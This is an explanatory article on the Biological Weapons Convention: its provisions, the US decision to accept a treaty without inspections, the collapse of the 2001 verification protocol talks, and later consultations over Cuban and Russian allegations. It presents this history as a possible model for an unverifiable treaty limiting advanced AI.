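# The Biological Weapons Convention as a Model for an AI Treaty Without Verification

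## What does the Biological Weapons Convention forbid, and why was it written without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological and toxin weapons. A biological weapon spreads a living agent, such as a bacterium or a virus, to sicken or kill people, animals or plants. A toxin weapon uses a poison that living things make, such as botulinum toxin. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. It has no inspectors, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001, yet nearly every state belongs to it.

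This history interests people who study how governments might agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much AI work is hard to observe from outside, so an agreement to restrain it might have to operate without reliable checks, as the BWC has for half a century.

*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence, under agreed rules, on whether parties are keeping a treaty. *Monitoring* means collecting information about another state's activities, with or without its consent. Photographing a laboratory by satellite is monitoring, and verification would also require an agreed way of deciding what the photograph shows. An *unverifiable treaty* is one whose parties cannot count on detecting a serious violation in time to respond to it. A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) is a report or contact meant to reduce suspicion without proving compliance. BWC members agreed in 1986 to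 exchange yearly declarations of this kind. A *taboo* is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as shameful, and not just as unwise or illegal. The BWC's parties used similar moral language in the preamble, declaring that using disease as a weapon would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

### The general purpose criterion

In Article I, the treaty's central ban, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes are medical ones such as vaccination, and protective purposes include testing masks and detectors. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

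Under Article I, whether a state may hold a biological agent depends on the agent's type and quantity and on the state's purpose in holding it, not on a list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

Under Article I, whether a state may grow a microbe depends on its purpose. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria in a fermenter, a sealed steel tank of warm, stirred broth, and process the culture into doses for soldiers or livestock. If a military laboratory grows the same species in the same tank to fill bombs, the state has broken the treaty, probably well before the first batch, since Article I covers development as well as production. Possessing the tank does not by itself show a violation, because the clause on equipment covers only things designed to use agents for hostile purposes, and engineers design fermenters to grow microbes. The type and quantity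 of the culture serve as evidence of its purpose. Testing a vaccine could justify growing a few grams of a virulent strain but not hundreds of kilograms.

Arms controllers use the term *dual use* for knowledge, equipment or activity that, like the fermenter, serves both permitted and forbidden ends. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) explains that the broad wording of the general purpose criterion brings every agent and technique under the ban, including any that scientists later discover or design. But whether work is legal depends on its intention, so a visitor who finds a fermenter full of bacteria may still not know what they are for.

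### What else the parties must do

Article II gave each party nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its agents, weapons and delivery equipment or turn them to peaceful use. No outside body monitored this. According to the historical account in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons*, the heads of all U.S. federal departments and agencies certified to the president in January 1976 that their own organisations had been in full compliance as of 26 December 1975.

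Article III bars each party from transferring the forbidden items to anyone, directly or indirectly, and from helping or encouraging any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory and anywhere else under its control. In practice, that means passing laws that bind companies, universities and private citizens.

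Articles V and VI set out what parties can do when they suspect a breach. Under Article V, they undertake to consult one another and cooperate to solve problems, either directly or through the United Nations. If that fails, Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, supplying all the evidence it can, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The United States, Russia and China are among the Council's five permanent members, each of which has a veto, so the states with the greatest capacity to run a large weapons programme can also block an inquiry. Under Article VII, parties must support assistance to a member that asks for it, but only once the Council decides that a violation has exposed that member to danger.

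Article X gives states something in return for their restraint. Parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and they must carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. The duty to share is in tension with Article III. If a government refuses to export a fermenter, it can say it is preventing a weapon, while the buyer can say it is being denied peaceful technology. The Lieber Institute notes that many states of the Global South have long pressed the richer biotechnology powers to share more.

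The treaty has no end date, but Article XIII allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### The ban on use

Article I does not mention *using* biological weapons, because an older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, already covered their use. States concluded the Protocol after poison gas had killed more than 100,000 people in the First World War. Its parties agreed not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods" in war, but they did not ban making or storing them. Many also attached reservations keeping the right to strike back in kind, which in effect reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use such weapons first. Several major powers had biological programmes by the Second World War, and Japan used biological weapons in China.

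When governments negotiated the BWC, some were reluctant to write a second ban on use alongside the Geneva Protocol, particularly as the Protocol also covered chemical weapons. The British draft had an article against use and the Soviet draft did not. American officials decided they need not insist on one, reasoning that a state forbidden to possess a weapon cannot use it. The final text addresses use indirectly, through a preamble that records the parties' determination "to exclude completely the possibility" of use and through Article VIII, which leaves every duty under the Protocol intact.

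Later meetings closed most of the remaining gap. The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years, where they can agree on how to interpret the text. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, the final declaration of the 1996 conference affirmed that use counts as a violation even though Article I does not name it. Article I also rules out retaliation in kind. A state that reserved the right under the 1925 Protocol to answer a biological attack with biological weapons would need a stock of them, which Article I forbids "in any circumstances".

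### The chemical treaty next door

By the Lieber Institute's count in February 2026, the BWC had 189 parties. Four more states had signed without ratifying, and four had done neither. Comoros and Kiribati were the latest to join, in 2025. The treaty has about as many parties as its sister agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, but the two have very different machinery for implementing them.

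| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | About four, in a support unit in Geneva | About 500, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague |
| Declarations | Yearly confidence-building reports, with no legal penalty for silence | Legally required, covering weapons, listed chemicals and industrial plants |
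| Inspections | None | Routine visits to declared sites, and "challenge" inspections at another party's request |
| Where an accusation goes | Consultation among parties, or the UN Security Council | The organisation's own council, which can draw on its inspectors |

The CWC also rests on a general purpose criterion, so a test of purpose does not by itself make inspection impossible. The CWC adds lists of chemicals with thresholds, and inspectors can compare a factory's records with what they find in its tanks. A chemical arsenal of military size is also easier to inspect because it runs to many tonnes, whereas a biological programme can destroy its stock and grow a new one from a small culture, possibly in an ordinary facility. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, and NTI lists this among the main obstacles to verifying the BWC.

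### From a British paper to a signing ceremony

For most of the 1960s, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In August 1968, Britain's disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper arguing for a new agreement on biological weapons alone. Britain believed that verification in the usual sense was not technically possible for these weapons, but that a ban was worth having anyway. It submitted a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969.

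The Soviet Union and its allies replied that September with a draft covering both kinds of weapon. Their representative argued that the Geneva Protocol had dealt with them together and that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and many states kept them to deter attack, so those states would want reliable assurance about their rivals before giving up their own. Biological weapons looked easier to deal with, and Washington saw no reason to delay a ban on them.

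Meanwhile the United States was reconsidering its own arsenal. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects declassified papers that trace the process almost week by week. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review because he expected public criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. In October the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on a scientific panel's recommendation that the country renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. The National Security Council met on 18 November, and a week later Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological warfare whether or not other countries did the same.

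Kissinger issued the formal order as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). It began by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare" and told officials to refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological *research* programme. The government kept its defensive research, which, according to Wampler's summary of the order, could include work on offensive uses where defence required it. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins.

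To carry out the president's order, the Department of Defense drew up plans to destroy the military's stocks, which included over 200 pounds of anthrax. But a Senate investigation in 1975 revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had defied the ban by keeping a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. For several years, the American government had failed to verify that it was complying with its own ban.

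The Soviet position changed on 30 March 1971, when Moscow and its allies proposed a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The draft borrowed most of the important concepts in the British text. On 5 August the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts, and in December the UN General Assembly commended the resulting treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls were inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham", mainly because it did not ban chemical weapons.

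The United States and the Soviet Union also treated the signing as an occasion for diplomacy. In the U.S. Department of State's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, presses Kissinger on whether Nixon will attend. Kissinger, who has recommended that he do so, promises a positive answer. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), the log of an Oval Office tape from the day of the ceremony, records Nixon and Kissinger discussing the president's remarks at the signing, the coming Moscow summit and the war in Vietnam. Part of the treaty's value to both governments was that it gave them something to sign. The Soviet Union became one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with Britain and the United States, and later expanded a secret weapons programme.

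### Why Washington accepted a treaty it could not check

In the spring of 1971, Kissinger pointed out in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon* that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. He wrote that inspection could not work without being extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as for the Soviet Union, and that biological weapons were of "questionable utility". All the agencies therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

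The "hence" in that sentence depends on the judgement about utility, which implies that a cheat would gain little. A system is not good enough just because it is the only one available. Kissinger added that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted. The United States had given up the weapons in 1969, so it surrendered nothing further by signing, and any restraint the treaty placed on others was a gain, even if nobody could measure it.

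That paragraph does not mention nuclear weapons, and the evidence that they influenced the decision is more indirect. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had given Kissinger studies of the risks and limited value of biological weapons, explained the reasoning in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. He said that the United States did not need biological weapons because it had the nuclear deterrent, and that by pioneering them it was showing many other states, and even non-state groups, how to destroy it. Meselson said this was a major argument in the papers that went to the president, but admitted that he had never met Nixon and did not know his motives. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled Nixon saying that the country would never use germs, so they were worthless as a deterrent, and that if anyone used them on Americans he would respond with nuclear weapons.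 Safire's account is from memory rather than a record made at the time, but it agrees with Meselson's.

Neither man claimed that the weapons did not work. Meselson called the idea that Washington thought them ineffective "a myth", though a useful one, since people who believe it have less reason to build them. As late as 1964, a retired general who had headed the American programme argued that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. "Of little use" meant of little use to a country that already had a more dependable way to threaten mass destruction and stood to lose if poorer states acquired a cheap one.

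Nixon also had political motives. He made his announcement at Fort Detrick, the home of the biological programme, to get the most favourable publicity. According to Wampler, Nixon privately wanted Kissinger to tell the White House staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, "couldn't have gotten" such results. He was also pleased to give "our house liberals something to think about".

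The same officials treated chemical weapons differently. In the summer of 1972, a few months after the BWC signing, Nixon ordered a review of the American position on a chemical ban. Summaries in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he wanted it to focus on how well verification methods would work and how acceptable they would be to the United States. His science adviser, Edward David, urged keeping the ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. The Defense Department preferred a treaty that would stop production and transfer but leave existing stockpiles alone. Kissinger wrote beside that option on a staff memorandum, "How could we monitor?" Negotiators took another twenty years to finish a chemical treaty, which included inspections.

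## Why did the attempt to add inspections fail in 2001?

By 1991 many governments were no longer content with a treaty that had no inspections. Negotiators were close to agreeing on inspections for chemical weapons, and Western governments suspected the Soviet Union and several smaller states of running secret biological programmes. At that year's review conference, some states proposed talks on a legally binding addition to the BWC, the *verification protocol*. In *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation to the talks that eventually followed, writes that the United States blocked the proposal because it believed no international body could verify compliance, and agreed only to a technical study.

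The study group, VEREX (short for "verification experts"), met five times over two years and examined 21 measures, including mandatory declarations and visits to facilities. Its members could not agree on how to verify the BWC, but they reported that each measure had features that might strengthen it. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation when the talks collapsed, wrote in *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (2010) that the report "mastered indecision". He pointed out that anyone who opposed negotiations at the next conference, in September 1994, would have had to reject two years of expert work. By then President Bill Clinton's administration had also softened the American position. It still doubted that anyone could verify the BWC but thought a protocol could deter some violations by making biological work more open.

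The 1994 conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft the protocol. Its mandate was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, 2024). These had to be reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible".

Ward thinks this mandate doomed the talks, because each bloc insisted on adding its own subject. Western states wanted measures to promote compliance, and Russia wanted definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, wanted measures to carry out Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. The group worked by consensus, so any participant could hold up the whole protocol over the part it cared about.

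Talks began in 1995. From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", with disputed wording in square brackets. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a complete draft that replaced the bracketed wording with his own compromises. This draft, which delegates called the composite text, was 210 pages long, according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*.

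### What the composite text would have required

Graham Pearson, Dando and Sims, three British academics who supported the protocol, went through the draft article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001). Pearson had previously run Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment.

Under the draft, each party would first have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for it, along with its defensive work over the previous ten years. It would then have filed a declaration every year covering:

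- biodefence programmes and their larger facilities;
- maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens;
- high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square metres that made vaccines or genetically modified certain agents;
- containment facilities of more than 100 square metres for plant diseases;
- sites that worked with listed agents or toxins in particular ways, such as producing them above a set capacity or turning them into aerosols;
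- certain plants producing vaccines or other microorganisms.

The list of agents served only to decide who had to declare, and left the general purpose criterion as it was.

A new organisation would have checked the declarations and made up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 would have been *transparency visits* to declared sites chosen at random. No country would have received more than seven of these in a year, and no site more than three in five years. A team of up to four people would have spent at most two days comparing the site with its declaration, and the host would have decided what the team could see inside. Some of the remaining visits would have offered technical help to states that asked for it.

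If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, the organisation or another party could ask for an explanation, then ask for a meeting, and then suggest that the state invite a visit. If no invitation came, the organisation's 51-state Executive Council could order a visit. But if a state had left a site out of its declaration, the organisation's director-general could only ask the state to declare it, although another party could also seek clarification.

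A party would have taken an accusation of cheating straight to the Council. It could request a *field investigation* of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak, or a *facility investigation* of a particular site, declared or not. It had to supply evidence beyond press reports, and the Council's voting rule depended on the allegation.

| Request | Council rule (members present and voting) |
| --- | --- |
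| Alleged attack on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes against |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority votes in favour |
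| Suspect facility | Goes ahead only if a simple majority votes in favour |

A country that suspected an attack on its own people could have brought in investigators almost at will, while a country that suspected a secret laboratory abroad would have had to win a vote. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories who had served on the American delegation until 1999, complained in *An Impractical Protocol* that 26 Council members could block an investigation on another state's territory. Requests to investigate a suspect facility were even easier to block than he suggested, since a tied vote would have stopped them.

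Once investigators arrived, they would have negotiated access with the host. The host would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would have made the final decision about what they could see.

### The American objections

On 25 July 2001, two days into the group's twenty-fourth session, Mahley announced that the United States could not support the composite text, even with changes. He said in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

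Mahley's argument about verification began with the number of facilities. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered an almost arbitrary selection of them and then sent visitors to a random sample of that selection, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also have taken place in the countries with the most biotechnology, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

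Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered him point by point the following month. They said the negotiators had only ever wanted a list of the most relevant facilities, not a complete inventory, and that this list was short. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. The United States had persuaded the others to reduce the number of biodefence and production sites that states had to declare, so its complaint that the list was incomplete was odd.

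That reply shows that the American position was inconsistent, but it does not address cheating at an undeclared site. Pearson and his co-authors assumed that states would declare about 2,500 facilities worldwide. With 90 transparency visits a year, an average declared site could expect a visit about once in 28 years. Inspectors could reach an undeclared site only through a clarification request or an investigation, because random visits would cover only declared sites.

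Pearson and colleagues argued that the protocol would deter cheating because a state doing forbidden work at a declared site could never be certain that visitors would miss it, and that a state planning to cheat would probably not join. In November 2001 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, claimed that the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor" by letting them appear to comply. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, again replied that violators would stay out for fear of exposure. If they were right, the protocol would mostly have monitored honest states, although other states might have learned something from a refusal to join.

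Mahley also said that American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. His critics replied that no inspection system gives complete information. They thought the protocol should be compared with the existing BWC, which had patchy voluntary reports and no visits. The underlying disagreement was about the protocol's purpose. According to Zelicoff, the US government would call a treaty verifiable only if its measures had at least an even chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. Pearson and his co-authors pointed out that the 1994 mandate contained nothing about uncovering illicit activity, and they judged the text by whether it would make states more open over time.

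Mahley said that declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence work would expose sensitive information, while narrower ones would allow cheats to hide violations. Companies worried that a plant's capacity could reveal how much they expected to sell, and that its layout could reveal what made it so efficient. They also worried that if a firm used its right to conceal things from inspectors, a rival or a hostile government could treat that as a sign of guilt.

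Pearson and colleagues replied that seven short visits a year would be a trivial burden for a country whose Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections annually. The comparison addresses disruption better than secrecy, since those inspectors work for the American government and the protocol's visitors would have included foreigners. Their better evidence was Mahley's own testimony to Congress in September 2000. He had said that chemical inspections had not exposed American secrets, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biology before any protocol took effect.

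The protocol's defenders had trouble answering both of Mahley's complaints at once. Because the host controlled access, a transparency visit was unlikely to leak a secret but also unlikely to find a weapon.

### What trial inspections found

Zelicoff describes American mock inspections from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university and medical-school laboratories and biodefence sites. The organisers picked inspectors who did not know the site or its staff, and gave each team the skills a real one would need. They tried several kinds of inspection, from routine checks of declarations to investigations of alleged weapons production or use. Only investigations of alleged use were reliable enough to confirm or rule out a violation. After general visits to legal sites, the inspectors were less confident than before that the sites were legal.

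Zelicoff gives three reasons. Vaccine production looks like weapons production until the final step of filling a weapon. Laboratories rarely keep central records of their organisms, so honest mistakes in a declaration can look like concealment. And sites vary so much in how they handle and store microbes that inspectors have no normal pattern to compare them with.

These results are the best evidence that routine visits could do harm, but they are limited. Zelicoff does not give the number of visits or any error rates, and he says the exercises were far from exhaustive. He also reports that one member of the National Security Council staff held back the results until late in the negotiations, which left other governments little time to examine or repeat the work.

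Other countries also ran trials. Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports submitted between 1996 and 2000. Britain and Brazil held a joint trial at a vaccine and serum plant, Iran held one at a similar plant, and Spain and Australia each tested a visit to a biodefence facility. Pearson and colleagues conclude that transparency visits posed minimal risk to commercial or military secrets. This is consistent with the American results, because a visit that protects a company's secrets may still give inspectors no information about weapons.

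American officials also made friendly practice visits to companies, which according to Mahley made industry more nervous. The draft focused on laboratories at the two highest of the four standard biological containment levels. Most American manufacturers classed themselves at level two and assumed they were exempt. The visiting officials found that many followed stricter procedures to satisfy drug regulators, and that these amounted to level three. Far more plants would therefore have been open to inspection than expected.

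### Would the talks have deadlocked anyway?

Pearson and colleagues record that when the July session opened, speakers representing over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed the composite text as the basis for adopting a protocol. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. On this evidence, the United States alone stopped a protocol that nearly all the other negotiating states wanted.

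Ward disagrees, arguing that the talks were heading for deadlock whatever the United States did, because several participants wanted a protocol that would have weakened the BWC. Russia had asked for definitions of more than a dozen of the treaty's terms, and one exasperated Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia had also asked for threshold quantities below which a stock of germs would be presumed legal. That presumption would have covered even a small culture kept to grow an arsenal.

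Export controls were another obstacle. Western governments coordinate theirs through the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting states. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign for the protocol to abolish such arrangements. Under their proposals, an exporter would have had to license a sale whenever the buyer gave assurances of peaceful use, and a panel of experts could have overruled a refusal. Ward objected that an exporter could defend a refusal before the panel only by revealing secret intelligence. The composite text left out most of these proposals. It asked states to regulate transfers through their own laws and to report their total yearly exports of four kinds of dual-use item.

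On 4 May 2001, a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran called for a return to the rolling text, which would have undone Tóth's compromises. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds.

Ward describes objections made in the spring and Pearson describes support expressed in July, and both accounts may be accurate. A government can accept a draft as the basis for a decision and still intend to fight over its terms. Reports that the United States would reject the text had been circulating since April, so a reluctant state could praise it without much risk of being bound by it. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes the hard-line members of the Non-Aligned Movement as no keener on a protocol than the United States appeared to be.

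That is good evidence of obstruction, but it doesn't prove that the talks were bound to fail. Ward notes that chairmen's drafts had broken similar deadlocks in the negotiations on chemical weapons and nuclear testing, after hard-liners won further concessions. He thinks the discontent was deeper this time. But he had been a senior member of the delegation that most people blamed, and because the United States withdrew, nobody could find out whether he was right.

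In principle, the majority could have gone ahead alone, but Russia and China were unlikely to sign unless the United States did, according to a 2001 article in Disarmament Diplomacy.

### Impossible, too costly or unwanted?

Probably nobody could have verified the BWC in the sense Washington wanted, which meant having a good chance of catching a cheat in time. VEREX had found no way to do it. United Nations inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere without notice, but Zelicoff reports that their directors still regretted failing to uncover the full biological programme. Even Pearson, Dando and Sims wrote, in a paper that Dando and Whitby quote, that the proposed protocol was not a verification protocol "in the narrow sense".

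The belief that compliance could not be verified does not explain why the United States rejected the protocol. The United States had joined the BWC itself knowing that it could not verify compliance. Clinton's negotiators then spent years on a protocol that they expected to fall short of verification. In 2022, Dando and Whitby note, an American official told the parties that they needed to explore "possible verification measures" again.

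Concern about disclosure was a bigger reason. The United States had given up almost nothing by signing the BWC, but the protocol would have opened its biodefence sites and companies to foreign visitors. Drug makers had already been through an exchange of visits with Russia, whose experts kept saying they could not "rule out" a military use for the plants they saw. Mahley recalls that some firms still dominated the market for certain off-patent drugs because their versions were slightly purer, in one case by as little as 3%. They feared that letting visitors see the production line would reveal their methods to competitors. At the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he denied that industry lobbying had decided the matter, but he later wrote that the Senate would not have approved a protocol without enthusiastic support from industry or the military.

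There is good evidence that concern about disclosure influenced the decision, but less evidence that disclosure would have done as much harm as Mahley claimed. European governments with their own drug industries accepted the same visits, and the published trials found little danger. The threat to biodefence is harder to judge because Mahley did not say which provisions worried him.

Politics also played a large part in the failure. Dando and Whitby quote Mahley's later admission that a protocol was "never a priority objective" for senior American leaders. Officials explained why other countries' ideas would not work, but nobody tried to develop alternatives. Pearson counts more than 450 working papers, of which the United States submitted 16 and South Africa 78. Ward describes how factions in Washington fought over the protocol from 1995 to 2000, which left the Western states without a leader.

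It is less clear how much the change of president mattered. Colin Powell, George W. Bush's secretary of state, said that Clinton's administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. But even a committed American government would have had to find terms that Russia and Iran would accept without weakening the protocol further.

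The best-supported explanation combines all three. The difficulty of detection kept the protocol weak, and the United States decided that a weak protocol was not worth the disclosure it would require. That was a political judgement, and the closest US allies made the opposite one despite facing the same technical limits. According to Whitehair and Brugger, the delegates spent the rest of the session trying to write a report on their work but could not finish it because they disagreed over whether to blame the United States.

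## How has the treaty survived since 2001?

The BWC stayed in force after the protocol talks collapsed, and no party withdrew. Many governments had hoped to adopt the protocol at the review conference that November, and the parties now had to decide what to do there instead.

### A conference that took a year

The conference opened on 19 November 2001. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that John Bolton, head of the American delegation, began by naming states that Washington believed were violating the treaty. Over the next three weeks, delegates still agreed on most of a list of modest measures, such as making violations a crime under national law and writing a code of conduct for scientists who work with dangerous microbes. On 7 December, the last day, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which had negotiated the protocol,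 and holding annual meetings instead. No other country wanted to end the mandate. European officials said they had received no warning, even at a meeting of Western states earlier that day, and Bolton replied that the last day is "when you negotiate".

A review conference adopts its final declaration by consensus, so the other delegates could not outvote him. They suspended the conference for eleven months to keep it from breaking down. A State Department official told Brugger that the conference had been in trouble anyway, because Iran and others objected to American wording on non-compliance and developing countries wanted a way to challenge refused exports. The official thought European governments had used the American proposal as an excuse. An official in Geneva, however, said that the proposal "just killed any chance" of a declaration.

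By September 2002 the United States no longer wanted even the annual meetings. Meier reports in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that Bolton told allies he wanted the suspended conference to end after a very short session, with no further meetings before 2006, and that he would again accuse states by name if it ran long. Tibor Tóth, who was presiding, answered with a one-page proposal for the parties to meet once a year for three years. They would discuss national laws and the security of pathogens in 2003, disease surveillance and the response to alleged attacks in 2004, and codes of conduct for scientists in 2005. They would not discuss compliance or any new agreement.

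Western governments presented the page as "take it or leave it". India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Cuba objected, then gave way on 14 November. The delegates had spent less than two hours in full session, and a review conference ended without a final declaration for the first time. They did not change the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so the group still formally exists, although it has not met since 2001.

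The parties saved their meetings by leaving out the subjects they disagreed about. Meier thought this was perhaps the best deal available, but warned that the treaty would come to look irrelevant if they never widened the agenda.

### Meetings, staff and the consensus rule

The parties renewed the annual meetings at later review conferences. In 2006 they also agreed to create the Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva that organises meetings, circulates drafts and collects the yearly declarations. The unit has no power to investigate anyone, and it has so few resources that at a negotiating session in December 2025, an intern edited the draft live on screen as delegates proposed amendments to one another's amendments. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), which describes the session, is one of the daily reports that Richard Guthrie writes for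 the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Eight non-governmental organisations founded the project during the resumed conference of 2002 to monitor the ban.

The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Guthrie recalls that several delegations wanted the Ad Hoc Group to carry on without American agreement, but the consensus rule prevented it.

Russia has since used the same rule over a smaller matter, objecting at each annual meeting since 2022 to the terms on which observers may take part. Until the parties agree on those terms, they cannot adopt rules of procedure, and without rules they can do little except set the dates of the next year's meetings. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) set aside three days that December for subjects such as the treaty's finances, its membership and the support unit's annual report. Russia blocked the agenda, and the meeting ended on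 its first day.

The consensus rule makes the treaty hard to strengthen, but it also makes membership safe, because a government can block a proposal it dislikes instead of leaving. New members also know that they cannot later be outvoted and forced to accept inspections. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* put the number of parties in 2022 at up to 185. By February 2026 there were 189, so the treaty was still gaining members while its annual meetings achieved almost nothing.

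### Cuba's accusation

The 1986 and 1991 review conferences turned Article V's duty to consult into a procedure that lets any party call a formal meeting of all the others. States have used it twice.

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of spraying *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, over the island from an aircraft. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that the parties met in Geneva for three days that August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. According to Soutar's summary, in a Voice of America report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, an American plane had crossed Cuba on its way to Colombia and part of Cuba did have an infestation, but the meeting could not establish that one had caused the other. The delegates saw no need for a field investigation. They asked diplomats from six countries, including Russia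 and Iran, to try to clarify by the end of the year what had happened.

That follow-up was inconclusive too. According to Think Global Health, a health policy website, the consultation produced a report on the substance of the case and another on procedure, but only the procedural report became public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the delegates weighed the evidence.

### Russia's accusations

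Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and soon stepped up its claims that American-funded laboratories there were doing work the treaty forbids. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes this as the escalation of a decade-long, low-level disinformation campaign. In June Russia sent the United States a list of questions, judged the answers inadequate and asked for a meeting under Article V. Most of the meeting took place from 5 to 9 September.

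Lentzos sets out the four parts of Russia's case:

- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare;
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that, it said, had little to do with the main diseases in Ukraine;
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- American funding for Ukraine through a Pentagon programme that helps other countries reduce threats from dangerous materials.

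Public-health laboratories also keep microbes and receive foreign money, so neither fact shows that a laboratory has a forbidden purpose. The United States and Ukraine rejected all the allegations and answered them with detailed technical briefings.

Eighty-nine parties, fewer than half of the membership, took part, along with Syria, which has signed but not ratified the treaty. Lentzos read their published statements and sorted their positions.

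| Position on the allegations | States |
| --- | --- |
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Made no such allegation, but backed Russia's use of the procedure or said that questions remained | 8, including China, Iran and Syria |
| Rejected the allegations | 42, besides the two accused |
| Took no side, but supported the treaty and its consultation procedure | 12 |
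| Attended without publishing a view | 25 |

Russia, which had called the meeting, was the only state that alleged a violation. The parties could not rule on the allegation, because any joint conclusion required Russia's agreement. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that they welcomed the efforts of all three states to clarify their positions and reached no consensus on the outcome.

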